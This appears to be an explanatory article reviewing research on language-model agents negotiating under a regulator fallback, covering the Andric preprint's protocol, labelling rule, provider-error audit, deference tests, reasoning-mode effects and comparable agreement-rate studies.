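# Why negotiations between language-model agents end with an authority deciding, and how other settlements can be reached

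## Negotiations between language-model agents with an authority as fallback

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a role, objectives and a turn to act. Researchers and companies now let such agents negotiate with each other, and in some of these negotiations an authority, such as a regulator, will settle whatever the parties leave open. The fallback, which is what happens if the parties do not agree, is then usually a decision by the authority.

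Most of the direct evidence on this arrangement comes from one preprint by a single author, *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026). In it, five agents bargain over limits on proprietary trading, in which banks trade for their own profit. The Capital Markets Authority is the regulator. Continental Bank has roughly $5 billion of revenue from market-making (standing ready to buy and sell securities) to defend, and Apex Financial is an investment bank. The Financial Industry Council, a trade association, wants clear-cut exemptions, while the Public Interest Alliance wants tighter definitions. The agents have at most 15 turns to settle five issues.

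In a run (one complete negotiation) with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in all five roles, the regulator speaks first and objects that nobody has tabled a concrete draft, so it "cannot endorse a 'direction' that may later embed unlimited exemptions". Every later move is a counter-proposal. On turn 15 the Public Interest Alliance still "cannot support a final rule" with open-ended exemptions. Time has then run out, so the open issues go to the regulator. Andric labels such an ending an authority decision, meaning that the negotiation closed without agreement and the fallback applied. He measures how the run ended, not the content of the rule that the regulator would then write.

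### What an agent sees and what it can do

The agents do not talk freely. On each turn the program that runs the simulation calls one agent and sends it a prompt. The prompt holds the agent's private brief, with its objectives in order of priority and its red lines (terms it must not accept). It also describes the scenario and reproduces the last five public turns. The agent answers with one of five moves and a short written rationale:

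- SUPPORT backs what is on the table.
- OPPOSE rejects it.
- CONCEDE gives ground.
- COUNTER answers with different terms.
- EXIT leaves the talks.

If the program cannot parse an answer, it enters OPPOSE in the agent's place.

A party can propose anything in its rationale, but only its move counts towards how the negotiation ends. Under the fixed rule used to label the runs, two parties have not agreed if both keep playing COUNTER, even if their texts have converged.

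The turn numbers in Andric's published excerpts fit a fixed rotation, with the regulator on turns 1 and 11, Continental on turn 7 and the Public Interest Alliance on turn 15. If that is right, each of the five agents gets only three moves in the fifteen-turn negotiation, and the five turns of history in its prompt contain one move from each party, including its own last move. An offer from the first round is therefore no longer visible in the third unless an agent has repeated it or kept a note of it.

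Runs of the same scenario differ because the program draws new values each time for outside attention, how much each party cares, and how closely the opponents coordinate. It also runs the models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much chance affects their choice of words. The exception is GPT-5.2, which does not accept a temperature setting.

Every prompt in every version of the experiment includes the same deadline rule: after the final turn, the authority will decide the unresolved issues "based on positions taken". Andric points out that because the rule is constant, it cannot explain why agents settle under one condition and not under another. It could still affect how often they settle overall. An agent that takes the wording literally has some reason to keep its stated position strong, since the authority will look at that position.

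The regulator is one of the five negotiators and also the authority that decides if they fail to agree. It has its own brief and the same five moves as the others, and in one run that did reach a compromise, it made the closing concession on turn 11. The other four have something to lose at the deadline, but it is harder to see what the regulator has to lose.

Andric built two further scenarios on the same protocol. The first repeats the trading-limits case, except that the industry coordinates through its trade association and presents a united front. In the original, its members disagree and could form coalitions with outsiders. The second scenario is set in an electricity emergency, where a Grid Reliability Authority negotiates over whose power to cut first. The other parties are energy-intensive manufacturers, data-centre and telecom operators, distribution utilities and a coalition for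 essential services. The stakes, participants and time pressure are new, but the moves and the labelling rule are the same. The change of subject may be slightly incomplete, since the agents in a published excerpt from the electricity scenario still call one another Apex, Continental and FIC, the names from the banking case.

### Negotiated rulemaking, the institution behind the scenarios

The outline of all three scenarios comes from negotiated rulemaking, a procedure used by US federal agencies. Normally an agency drafts a proposed rule, publishes it, takes public comments and then issues the final version. *Negotiated Rulemaking* (Carey, 2021), a report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that in the negotiated form the agency first convenes a committee of the affected interests to write the proposed rule. This was meant to make rulemaking less adversarial and reduce lawsuits.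 Congress endorsed the practice in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, which limits committees to 25 members unless the agency needs more.

Consensus under the Act means unanimity among the interests on the committee, unless the committee adopts another definition. Some committees have, including a Transportation Department committee on accessible aircraft lavatories that allowed up to two negative votes in each issue area. If a committee fails to reach consensus, it may report the points on which it did agree, and the agency writes its own proposal. Even if the committee reaches consensus, the Act does not require the agency to adopt it, though Carey notes that an agency that ignored a consensus would invite criticism and possibly litigation.

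The double role of Andric's regulator comes directly from this institution. The U.S. Code's *Conduct of committee activity* gives the agency's representatives on the committee "the same rights and responsibilities as other members", but bars anyone who represents the agency on matters of substance from chairing the meetings.

Few agencies now use the procedure voluntarily. Carey mentions the staff and time it takes, and a lack of enthusiasm in the White House office that reviews regulations. Congress requires some agencies to use it, above all the Department of Education. Two of that department's committees in 2025 show how the fallback affects people.

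The first committee met from 30 June to 2 July to decide which employers should qualify under Public Service Loan Forgiveness, a programme that cancels student debt for public-service workers. The U.S. Department of Education's list of members, *2025 Negotiated Rulemaking* (2025), names a department official as "Federal Negotiator" alongside representatives of borrowers, veterans and state officials. The department made 15 substantive changes in response to the committee, according to its announcement, but a single negotiator opposed the final text, which was enough to prevent consensus. NAICU, an association of private colleges, noted in *Negotiated Rulemaking on Public Service Loan Forgiveness Fails to Reach Consensus* that the department could now publish language of its own choosing, but expected it to keep the changes it had made during the talks.

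In November another committee took up the definition of a "professional student", and the department openly used the fallback as leverage. According to the transcript, the U.S. Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE) Session 2, Day 4, Afternoon* (2025), Under Secretary Kent read out the concessions his side had made. He told the negotiators that if they reached consensus, the department was bound to publish the agreed text as its proposal. (Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, describes the same commitment, with limited exceptions. The commitment goes further than the general Act.) Without consensus, the department could reconsider every concession on his list. He said he did not mean to bully anyone into voting. The facilitator then called for a show of thumbs and counted four up, five in the middle and none down.

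One show of thumbs does not establish that the threat worked, since the negotiators may have found the text tolerable anyway. But Kent's negotiators stood to lose gains they had already made if they let the authority decide. In Andric's simulation, the prompt's deadline rule, as quoted, sets no such penalty for failing to agree.

### Private notes, provider reasoning and the model underneath

Andric compared three conditions. In the baseline, an agent receives the standard prompt and keeps no private notes. In the ledger condition, called "bounded reflection" in the preprint's first version, the agent rewrites five short notes on the state of the negotiation before each move, and no other agent sees them. In the third condition, which Andric calls "native", the developer's own reasoning mode is on, so the model generates private deliberation before it answers that even the researcher can't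 see.

He ran these conditions on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, except that GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode. In each run, one model plays all five parties. Runs with the same scenario, model and condition form a cell, and each cell in the main comparison has 15 runs.

The ledger and provider reasoning both let an agent work privately before it moves. The ledger is part of the scaffold, which is everything someone puts around a model to change how it acts, such as prompts, memory, rules and procedures. Provider reasoning comes with the model itself. Developers make a model in two broad stages. They pretrain it to predict human text, then post-train it to be an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer or can check as correct. Anyone who deploys an agent can rewrite its scaffold but mostly has to take the post-training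 as the developer delivers it, so it matters in practice whether a failure to agree comes from the scaffold or from post-training.

### Simulating people, bargaining for a client, deciding as a group

Researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, negotiators and stakeholders in policy exercises, and Andric argues that this requires a "sampler", a model meant to reproduce the spread of human behaviour. People hesitate, misread their leverage, concede late and accept mediocre deals, and a sampler should do these things about as often as people do. A "solver", by contrast, is a model meant to find the best move. An excellent solver can be a very poor sampler, as a strong chess program would be if it were used to simulate club players.

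In a simulation meant to sample possible outcomes, one run that ends with the authority deciding is acceptable, because real committees also fail to agree, sometimes by a single vote. The problem shows only over many runs, so reading one transcript would not reveal it. If every simulated committee ends with the authority deciding, an agency that uses these simulations to rehearse a draft rule will conclude that convening the parties is pointless, and it will conclude the same about any other draft.

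In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's Claude models negotiated for both buyers and sellers in a classifieds market for its San Francisco staff. In December 2025, 69 employees took part with $100 each, according to NDTV, which cited TechCrunch. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should negotiate, and Anthropic turned the answers into each agent's instructions. In one week the agents completed 186 transactions worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, an average of about $22 each. If two agents could not agree on a price, the fallback was no sale.

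When the same kind of bargaining has an authority as fallback, a failure to agree becomes hard to judge. An agent that holds out until the authority decides has served its client well if the decision beats the last offer, and badly if it does not. An agent that concedes to close a deal may have done worse by its client than one that let the talks fail. Others are starting to test agents that bargain on a user's behalf. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for such personal agents, and includes institutional pressure among the difficulties they face.

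Agents can also decide as a group, with no outside person for each to imitate or represent. In *NomicLaw* (2025), they write law together over five rounds per case. In each round, every agent proposes a rule for a dilemma in AI governance, justifies it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earns each agent 5. No authority decides if the vote fails, but the scoring still provides a fairly comfortable fallback, since agents that all vote for themselves get 5 points each even though nothing passes.

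In this use, a decision by the authority means the group did not do its job. The question goes back to whoever posed it, along with a record of the disagreement. Sometimes the person in charge wants this, because a split among the agents is a sensible reason to bring in a human. But if the agents split on every question, a split doesn't indicate how hard the question is, and the authority might as well have decided at the start.

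## What an authority decision is, and how it differs from deference

An authority can get what it wants from a negotiation in at least four ways, and only one of them begins with the parties failing to agree. The differences are easier to see in an invented case where three ferry companies, Northline, Harbour Star and Petrel, all want the 8 a.m. berth in a busy port, and the port authority has the power to assign it.

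In the simplest version, they argue until the deadline, nobody gives way, and the port authority awards the berth to Northline as the fallback. Andric intends the label "authority decision" for endings like this one.

In another version, the port authority mentions on the first morning that it would like Northline to have the berth. It offers the other two companies nothing in return, but they drop their claims because they don't think it is their place to argue, and everyone signs. This is deference, which means giving up a position because of another party's rank or power rather than the terms on offer. The port authority gets its way as fully as before, but this time with a signed agreement.

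Suppose instead that the companies vote, and that the port authority alone chooses what they vote on. Rotating the berth daily would leave all three better off than they are now, but the port authority never puts rotation on the ballot. It proposes a timetable that gives Northline the berth and Harbour Star a better afternoon slot, and those two pass it over Petrel's objection. The authority prevailed because it controlled the ballot, not because anyone yielded to its rank. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) gave one of three model-run representatives the same control over the ballot, and compromises that would have benefited all three often never reached a vote.

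In the last version, the companies agree in writing to rotate the berth, and the port authority sets their agreement aside and issues its own timetable. The US Negotiated Rulemaking Act leaves agencies free to overrule a committee in this way. Among language-model agents, the nearest parallel is the hierarchical team in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), where a manager agent reviews the worker agents' output and can send it back. Sending work back is milder than overruling the workers, since they can try again.

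Northline gets the 8 a.m. berth in all four versions, so the final allocation doesn't show how the authority prevailed. But the versions need very different remedies. Better bargaining would help companies that deadlock. It wouldn't help companies whose agreement the authority will discard, and companies that defer already agree too easily.

Andric's protocol rules out two of the four routes. The regulator can't control the ballot, because any party can propose terms on its turn. It also can't overrule an agreement, because the protocol has no later step for doing so. Parties can still defer, but deferring produces an agreement, so most of these runs are not labelled authority decisions.

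### Telling deference apart from a bad fallback

Deference is hard to identify from the outcome alone, because a party that gives in to an authority may simply prefer the authority's terms to the alternative. Under Secretary Kent told the "professional student" committee that the department could reconsider its concessions if there was no consensus. One negotiator might then have accepted the text to keep those concessions, which would be a choice between two sets of terms. Another might have voted the same way because they would accept any text an Under Secretary put forward, which would be deference.

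To separate the effect of rank from the effect of an offer's content, a researcher has to keep the offer fixed and vary the rank of whoever makes it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a test for "authority deference bias", which arises when agents with authority "sway decisions beyond what their evidence alone would justify". In a simulated clinic, one agent applies the treatment guidelines correctly, while another, in the role of a senior clinician, recommends a mistaken plan. Two further agents check the case and write the final treatment plan. The clinician's recommendation is the same in every run, but these two agents read a text about the clinician's experience in only some runs. If the final plan follows the clinician more often in those runs, the cause is the clinician's rank and not the content of the recommendation.

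Deference can also be measured as a rate. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the small model GPT-4.1-nano deferred 76% of the time at equal status and 37% in the high-status condition.

An authority-decision label doesn't involve comparisons like these, and a large number of such labels suggests, if anything, that the parties are not yielding. An agent that is still playing COUNTER on turn 15 has not given up its position. It may be content to let the authority decide, which could be called deference in a looser sense, but it keeps its demands on the record to the end. The ferry companies that deferred withdrew theirs on the first morning.

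### The labelling rule

Andric does not ask a language model to judge how a run ended. A short program looks at the moves in the last ten turns and applies five tests in order, stopping at the first one that fits:

1. Breakdown: at least one move is EXIT.
2. Consensus: at least 80% of the moves are SUPPORT or CONCEDE, and the most recent full round consists of nothing else.
3. Compromise: at least 30% of the moves are CONCEDE, and they come from at least two agents.
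4. Authority decision: at least five turns have passed and the authority has not left the talks.
5. Deadlock: anything that remains.

The fifth label never occurs, because the authority never exits. It doesn't cover ordinary deadlock, which falls under the fourth label. If the agents speak in a fixed rotation, as the published excerpts suggest, ten turns make two rounds, and each of the five agents has two moves that count. Consensus then requires eight favourable moves out of ten, and compromise requires three concessions.

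The order of the tests matters because some runs would pass more than one. Ten CONCEDE moves in a row meet the conditions for both consensus and compromise, and the run is labeled consensus because that test comes first. A single EXIT determines the label even if the other nine moves are SUPPORT.

The rule counts an outcome as an authority decision whenever the parties fall short of the two tests for agreement, even if the authority does nothing to bring it about and the parties never ask for a ruling. Andric acknowledges that ending without agreement is the default in his set-up, so the informative result is which conditions depart from it.

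Because the rule is mechanical, anyone can check it. An independent reimplementation gave the same label as the original for all 495 runs in the main comparison. This agreement shows that the rule is unambiguous, but not that its categories match what a human observer would call a deal.

### Three hard cases

If the regulator puts forward a draft in the first round and everybody, including the regulator, plays SUPPORT for the last ten turns, the run counts as consensus, because all ten moves and the whole of the last round are favourable. The label is the same whether the parties liked the draft or accepted it only because it came from the regulator. Parties that defer by playing CONCEDE also push the run towards one of the two agreement labels. Outright deference is therefore not normally counted as an authority decision.

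In one odd exception, a run counts as an authority decision even though everyone else has accepted the authority's text. This happens when the four other parties support the regulator's draft, the window contains no concessions, and the regulator plays COUNTER in the last round, perhaps to tighten its own wording. The COUNTER means the last round is not fully favourable.

The same requirement produces the second hard case. Suppose a run has seven SUPPORT moves, two CONCEDE moves and one COUNTER, which comes in the last round. Nine of the ten moves are favourable, well above the 80% line, but the late COUNTER rules out consensus. The run isn't a compromise either, because it has only two concessions and SUPPORT doesn't count towards that test. It is therefore an authority decision, although most people reading the transcript would say that the parties had nearly settled. It would have been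 a consensus if the COUNTER had come one round earlier, or a compromise if one of the SUPPORT moves had been a CONCEDE and the concessions had been spread over two agents.

If two agents make three CONCEDE moves between them and the other seven moves are COUNTER, exactly 30% of the moves are concessions, so the run is a compromise. But each agent moves twice in the window, so one agent has conceded twice, another has conceded once, and the other three have only played COUNTER. Continental and Apex could concede to each other over market-making while the Public Interest Alliance still rejects the exemptions and the regulator still rejects the draft. The run would count as a negotiated settlement with those core demands still open.

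The rule can therefore miss a near-agreement or classify an outcome as a compromise even when most of the parties have not moved.

How much the second case distorts the published results depends on how many runs come close to the threshold. The best cell to check is DeepSeek V3.2 with provider reasoning in the electricity scenario, because Andric reports more varied moves there than in any other cell without the ledger. He counted 41 SUPPORT moves and 8 CONCEDE moves over its 15 runs, an average of just over three favourable moves out of fifteen per run. The near-miss above needs nine in the last ten turns, so it can't be typical of this cell, though a single run might resemble it. The cell was even further from compromise, since with 8 concessions in total, at most two runs could have contained the three that the test requires.

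Andric also changed the rule's minimum length for an authority decision from five turns to four and to six, and no run changed its label. This was a weak test, because a run that never reaches agreement normally continues to turn 15 and so meets all three minimums. He then relabelled the runs under nine pairs of thresholds for compromise and consensus, and the ledger produced more agreement than provider reasoning did under all nine.

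The second check is more useful, but it supports only the ranking of the conditions, and individual runs may have changed labels. Moving a percentage up or down also leaves the rest of the rule unchanged, including that SUPPORT never counts towards compromise.

### Active bargaining and repeated counter-offers

Very different negotiations can end in an authority decision, and Andric sorts the failed runs into two kinds. He calls a run "active unresolved bargaining" if at least one agent played SUPPORT or CONCEDE, and a "counter-repetition deadlock" if none did. He doesn't count moves that the program inserted because it could not read an answer.

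The GPT-5.2 run about trading limits is a pure case of repeated counter-offers. A published excerpt from DeepSeek in the electricity scenario shows active bargaining. Near the end, one agent supports another's proposal because it protects operating windows for safety-critical functions. On the final turn, the public-interest agent still plays COUNTER to "surgically remove FIC's cost-recovery clause while preserving the operational core". By then the parties agree on much of a framework but not on who pays, and they have no turns left to settle it.

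Even one SUPPORT among fourteen COUNTER moves is enough for a run to count as active bargaining, so the category includes runs that came close to a deal and runs in which one agent briefly agreed with another. The other category is also a little wider than its name suggests, since it would include a run that mixed OPPOSE and COUNTER.

Agents can also change their positions while repeatedly playing COUNTER. In the first version of his preprint, Andric noted that Gemini's agents in the baseline kept playing COUNTER even though what they wrote shifted somewhat. A party can adopt most of a rival's text, change one clause and call the result a counter-proposal. Andric defends counting such runs as failures by comparing them with real negotiations, which are recorded as ending without a deal if the parties' positions converge but nobody ratifies the result.

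We can't infer what the agents were trying to do from either kind of failure. Andric wrote simple programs to play the same roles, and two of them reproduced the two patterns. A "hardliner" always plays COUNTER, so it produced repeated counter-offers. A "reciprocal" program, which mostly waits for another party to soften before it concedes, never reached agreement in 15 runs, but 10 of them contained genuine softening. A group can therefore bargain actively and still fail simply because each party is waiting for another to concede first.

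### When faulty data look like a failure to agree

The program records unparseable answers, empty answers and errors from the model's provider as OPPOSE, and it tags every such turn as faulty. OPPOSE counts towards neither kind of agreement, so each fault makes an authority decision more likely.

Other researchers also replace unusable answers with a default move, though not always a hostile one. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), where agents choose between actions A and B, an unreadable choice becomes B and the program records an error. One of the games in *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for testing social and strategic reasoning, replaces an invalid action with "cooperate". If Andric had used CONCEDE as his default, it would have created the opposite bias, and a model that returned only errors would have appeared to reach consensus every time. *Byzantine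 Cheap Talk* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure, which never guesses a move from words in the answer. The program asks the model again with a reminder of the required format, and if that fails too, it flags the round and leaves it out of the statistics.

In Andric's first batch of GPT-5.2 runs in the electricity scenario, every turn returned a provider error. The batch had 225 turns in each of three cells (the baseline, the ledger and provider reasoning), and the program entered OPPOSE for all 675. Under the labelling rule, ten OPPOSE moves make an authority decision, so all 45 runs would have counted as failures to agree, although the model had not made a single move.

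Andric discarded the batch and reran the electricity scenario for both OpenAI models. This time the models made every move. With provider reasoning on, GPT-5.2 still ended all 15 runs in authority decisions, so the broken and sound batches had the same label and could be told apart only by the tags on individual turns.

This kind of error also occurs outside negotiation. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports two batches of mathematical tasks that used up their allotted rounds without calling the model, one because of a spending limit and the other because of an expired credential. The evaluation recorded them as failed proofs. The paper proposes aborting when a turn consumes nothing, which keeps the empty attempt out of the results.

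#### The per-turn audit

Andric's remedy was to record, for each turn in the runs with provider reasoning, whether the move came from the model's own answer, from an answer without a valid move, or from a provider error. He also reports a much stricter measure, the share of runs in which every turn was well-formed. A run fails this measure if a single rationale is badly formatted, even if all fifteen moves are readable.

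He then tested how much the faults could matter by recoding each faulty turn as CONCEDE instead of his default, OPPOSE, and applying the labelling rule again. CONCEDE is the most favourable move possible because it counts towards both consensus and compromise. If a run is still an authority decision, the OPPOSE moves that the program inserted cannot have produced its label. The figures below cover all three scenarios, with 45 runs for each model.

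| Model, with provider reasoning | Moves from the model's own answers | Runs with every turn well-formed | Runs that become agreements after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 94–99% | 27–87% | 0 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91–95% | 13–47% | 5 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 of 45 |

The ranges give the lowest and highest of the three scenarios. Andric's first version relied on the stricter measure and concluded that provider reasoning made DeepSeek materially less reliable at following the protocol. The turn-by-turn audit suggests a smaller problem, since more than nine in ten moves were genuine even in the worst cell. The recoding changes only DeepSeek's result, and three of the five runs that change are in the electricity scenario. Even there, 12 of 15 runs remain authority decisions under the most generous assumption.

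The audit also led him to withdraw an earlier conclusion. He had run GPT-5.2 with the ledger and provider reasoning together, and all 15 runs ended in authority decisions. In the first version, he concluded that reasoning completely overrode the effect of the notes. But 64% of the moves in those runs were OPPOSE entries made by the program, and no run was well-formed throughout. In the latest version, he treats the result as a breakdown in the format of the answers.

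Gemini had a similar problem when Andric set its reasoning effort to high. Only 56% to 58% of the moves were genuine, and recoding the faulty ones changed the outcome of 14 of 15 runs to agreement. He draws no conclusions about behaviour from those runs.

Recoding an inserted OPPOSE does not change how the other agents replied to it. They presumably saw it in the public history, so they may have responded to an objection that nobody made. To avoid this problem, Andric also dropped every run that contained a faulty turn. With provider reasoning on, that left four Gemini runs and seven DeepSeek runs in the original trading-limits case, and five DeepSeek runs in the electricity scenario. All sixteen ended in authority decisions. The numbers are small, but no inserted move could have influenced these runs.

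## How often the authority ends up deciding

When the agents in Andric's main comparison had no ledger, the authority decided the outcome in 314 of 315 runs. Provider reasoning did not make agreement more common, as the authority decided all 135 runs with it and 179 of the 180 baseline runs. With the ledger, the agents reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs.

The table counts authority decisions across the three scenarios. Each model has 15 runs per scenario, so 45 in each condition.

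| Model | Baseline | Provider reasoning | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 together | 89 of 90 | 45 of 45 (GPT-5.2 only) | 33 of 90 |
| All models | 179 of 180 | 135 of 135 | 39 of 180 |

The ledger figure for the two OpenAI models is the total minus the Gemini and DeepSeek counts in the preprint's first version, so it depends on those counts not having changed later. The single baseline agreement must have come from a run with an OpenAI model, because every baseline run with Gemini or DeepSeek ended with the authority deciding.

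Without the ledger, the scenario made almost no difference. The agents failed to agree both when the industry was divided and when it was united, and on electricity cuts as well as bank trading. With the ledger, the outcome depended a good deal on the model. Gemini's agents settled all 15 runs of the original trading-limits case, while GPT-5.2's settled only 5.

### Identical runs and varied runs

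With provider reasoning on, GPT-5.2 played COUNTER on every turn of every run, 225 times in each scenario and 675 times in total. The random differences the program introduces between runs did not change any of its moves.

DeepSeek behaved very differently in the electricity scenario. In 14 of its 15 runs (93%), at least one agent softened, which Andric defines as first playing OPPOSE or COUNTER and later playing SUPPORT or CONCEDE. No two runs followed the same sequence of moves, but the authority still decided all 15.

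The next table compares the three models with provider reasoning. Each entry gives three counts out of 15 runs, for the original trading-limits case, the united-front version and the electricity scenario. The first column of counts excludes moves that the program inserted for unreadable answers.

| Model, with provider reasoning | Runs with any SUPPORT or CONCEDE | Different sequences of moves | Agreements |
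|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 2, 1, 4 | 9, 9, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10, 11, 14 | 14, 15, 15 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Baseline cells produced between one and six different sequences, and ledger cells produced between nine and fifteen. By this count, DeepSeek with provider reasoning resembles a group of agents using the ledger, but its outcomes match those of the baseline.

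#### How action entropy works

Andric also measures variety with action entropy, which is higher when a run's moves are spread more evenly over the five types. The entropy in bits is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over the five types, where *p* is each type's share of the run's moves. Dividing this by its maximum, log₂ 5 (about 2.32), puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a run has 12 COUNTER moves and 3 SUPPORT moves. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. That is 0.31 on the normalised scale. Fifteen COUNTER moves would score 0, and three moves of each type would score 1.

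Swapping the two numbers gives a run with 12 SUPPORT moves and 3 COUNTER moves, and the entropy is still 0.31. If the three COUNTER moves come early, this run ends in consensus, whereas the first one ends in an authority decision. A settlement depends on which move is more common, who makes each move and when, but the formula includes none of these.

In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's agents had an average variety score of 0.54 (reported as 1.256 bits in the preprint's first version) and never agreed. Gemini's agents with the ledger were less varied, averaging 0.38 after the same conversion from bits, but they agreed in 13 of 15 runs.

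Negotiations are more varied when one DeepSeek agent backs a rival's plan and another rejects it. But to settle, several agents have to concede on the same package at about the same time, and with three moves each they have few chances to do so.

Provider errors can also inflate the entropy, because the program recorded each one as OPPOSE. A run with fourteen COUNTER moves and one OPPOSE has a normalised entropy of 0.15, which is Gemini's average with provider reasoning in the original trading-limits case. Gemini averaged 0.87 provider errors per run there. If the published average includes those entries, they could account for most of Gemini's apparent variety. Errors are less likely to explain DeepSeek's variety, since 14 of its 15 electricity runs contain at least one SUPPORT or CONCEDE that the model itself produced.

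### What provider reasoning changes

The main comparison can't show whether provider reasoning makes agreement less likely, because only one of the 180 baseline runs ended in agreement and the rate could hardly fall further. It could have shown that reasoning makes agreement more likely, but it found no such benefit.

A better place to look for harm is where agents otherwise agree. In the original trading-limits case, Andric ran the ledger and provider reasoning together, and the first version of his preprint gives the results. Gemini fell from 15 agreements in 15 runs with the ledger alone to 7 in 15 with both. DeepSeek fell from 14 to 12. (The GPT-5.2 runs were too faulty to use.)

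Gemini's drop is unlikely to be chance over 15 runs, but DeepSeek's could easily be. This gives some evidence that reasoning makes agreement harder for one model in one scenario. However, provider reasoning also makes Gemini produce more unreadable answers, which count as OPPOSE and may explain some of the drop.

#### More effort and more room

Developers often let users choose how much reasoning effort a model uses. In the main comparison, Gemini ran at medium effort and GPT-5.2 at high, so Gemini's agents might have failed to settle because they reasoned too little or too much. Andric tested this in 90 further Gemini runs at different effort levels, and none reached agreement.

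Many of Gemini's answers at the highest effort level were unreadable, so those runs should count for little. At the levels where the answers stayed readable, changing the effort did not produce a settlement.

Another concern is that DeepSeek's output limit may have affected its results. A model's output limit, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), can cover its private deliberation as well as its answer, so a long deliberation may leave the answer cut short or missing. The original comparison also gave DeepSeek different limits with the ledger and with provider reasoning. Andric therefore reran DeepSeek's reasoning cells with a higher limit, and 43 of the 45 runs ended without agreement.

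The other two did reach agreement, so agents with provider reasoning can settle under this protocol despite the figure of 135 out of 135, though they rarely do. Even with these two, DeepSeek falls far short of the 41 agreements it reached in 45 runs with the ledger.

#### Other settings

In the original trading-limits case, Gemini's baseline agents were allowed only 384 tokens per answer, while agents with the ledger were allowed 1,024. Andric raised the limit to 1,024 in all six baseline cells for Gemini and DeepSeek, and the authority decided all 90 runs. Lack of space to write therefore doesn't explain why these agents fail to settle.

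Temperature didn't explain it either. With Gemini in the original trading-limits case, he tried 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with ten runs at each setting. No baseline run or run with provider reasoning reached agreement at any temperature. The mix of moves shifted somewhat with temperature, so here too the variety of moves changed without changing the outcome.

He also tested two slightly altered versions of the scenario, again for Gemini with provider reasoning. One made it slightly clearer who would decide if the talks failed, and the other hardened one party's private brief. The authority decided all 15 runs of each version.

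All these changes leave most of the protocol unchanged, including the five moves the agents choose from and the rule that labels the result. The reruns make it unlikely that one unlucky setting explains why so many negotiations ended with an authority deciding, but they can't show how the same models would behave with a different set of moves or a longer negotiation.

### How the explanation changed

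The first version of the preprint appeared in April 2026 under the title *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation*. Andric built the study around his observation that provider reasoning seemed to narrow the range of behaviour in earlier simulations. He proposed "game-solving pressure" as the mechanism, in which a model trained to reason treats the negotiation as a problem with a best answer, works out a strong position and holds to it. People who negotiate with less foresight would drift, concede and sometimes settle for a mediocre deal.

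Reasoning could plausibly explain why GPT-5.2's agents held their positions for 675 turns, but this explanation fits the baseline badly. If reasoning causes rigidity, agents without it should be less rigid. Gemini's agents had no provider reasoning, yet they failed to agree in all 15 runs of the first scenario, and none of them softened their position.

DeepSeek's results fit the account even less well. In the same scenario, its agents softened in 2 of 15 baseline runs and in 10 of 15 runs with provider reasoning, and normalised entropy rose from 0.03 to 0.37. Provider reasoning made the agents more flexible, at least in their moves, but they still didn't settle.

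The April version already contained these figures, along with the caveats that agents "often" ended up in the same place without reasoning and that reasoning could bring back some variety. But its title and central argument presented reasoning as the cause. A reader who took away only those would have concluded that switching off the reasoning mode might bring back negotiated settlements, which it doesn't do in this protocol.

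The latest version, *Diversity Without Fidelity*, adds controls from early July 2026 and drops that explanation. According to this version, the agents already fail to agree in the baseline, and provider reasoning doesn't fix that. The new title fits the DeepSeek result, in which the agents make diverse moves but every negotiation ends the same way.

The correction matters because the two readings call for different fixes. If reasoning were the cause, a researcher could choose a model without it. But if the agents already fail to settle in the baseline, the cause must be something the baseline and the reasoning runs share, such as the prompt, the protocol or the models' training. Andric's study cannot separate these possible causes because every cell uses the same deadline rule and the same labels for moves.

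The revised claim is also easier to support because it doesn't require knowing what happens in a model's private deliberation, which each developer implements differently and Andric cannot observe.

### How far the figures reach

The figure of 314 out of 315 rests on less independent evidence than it suggests, because the 315 runs come from 21 cells that all share one author's protocol and labelling rule. In GPT-5.2's reasoning cells, the fifteenth identical run adds little to the first few. Each run also uses one model for all five parties, so the figures don't show what happens when different models negotiate, such as a DeepSeek regulator with GPT-5.2 banks.

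All four models were available in April 2026. No independent replication is known, nor any test of this protocol on models released later that year. The study also wasn't preregistered, so Andric did not publicly commit to his hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. That is common in this field, but it is a reason to put more weight on the raw counts than on the explanation for them, especially since the explanation has already changed once.

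### Agreement rates in other studies

Language-model agents often do reach agreements in other settings, so a simple inability to agree doesn't explain the low rates. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time, though they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the study's theoretical benchmark for rational agents.

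Agreement was less common in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where 330 of 1,080 trials (31%) ended without a deal. Instructions seem to have mattered, since agents told to be fair generally agreed more often than pairs told to be aggressive. About a fifth of the failed trials contained cooperative exchanges, which the study calls "Constructive Reciprocity". DeepSeek's softening likewise occurred in talks that later failed.

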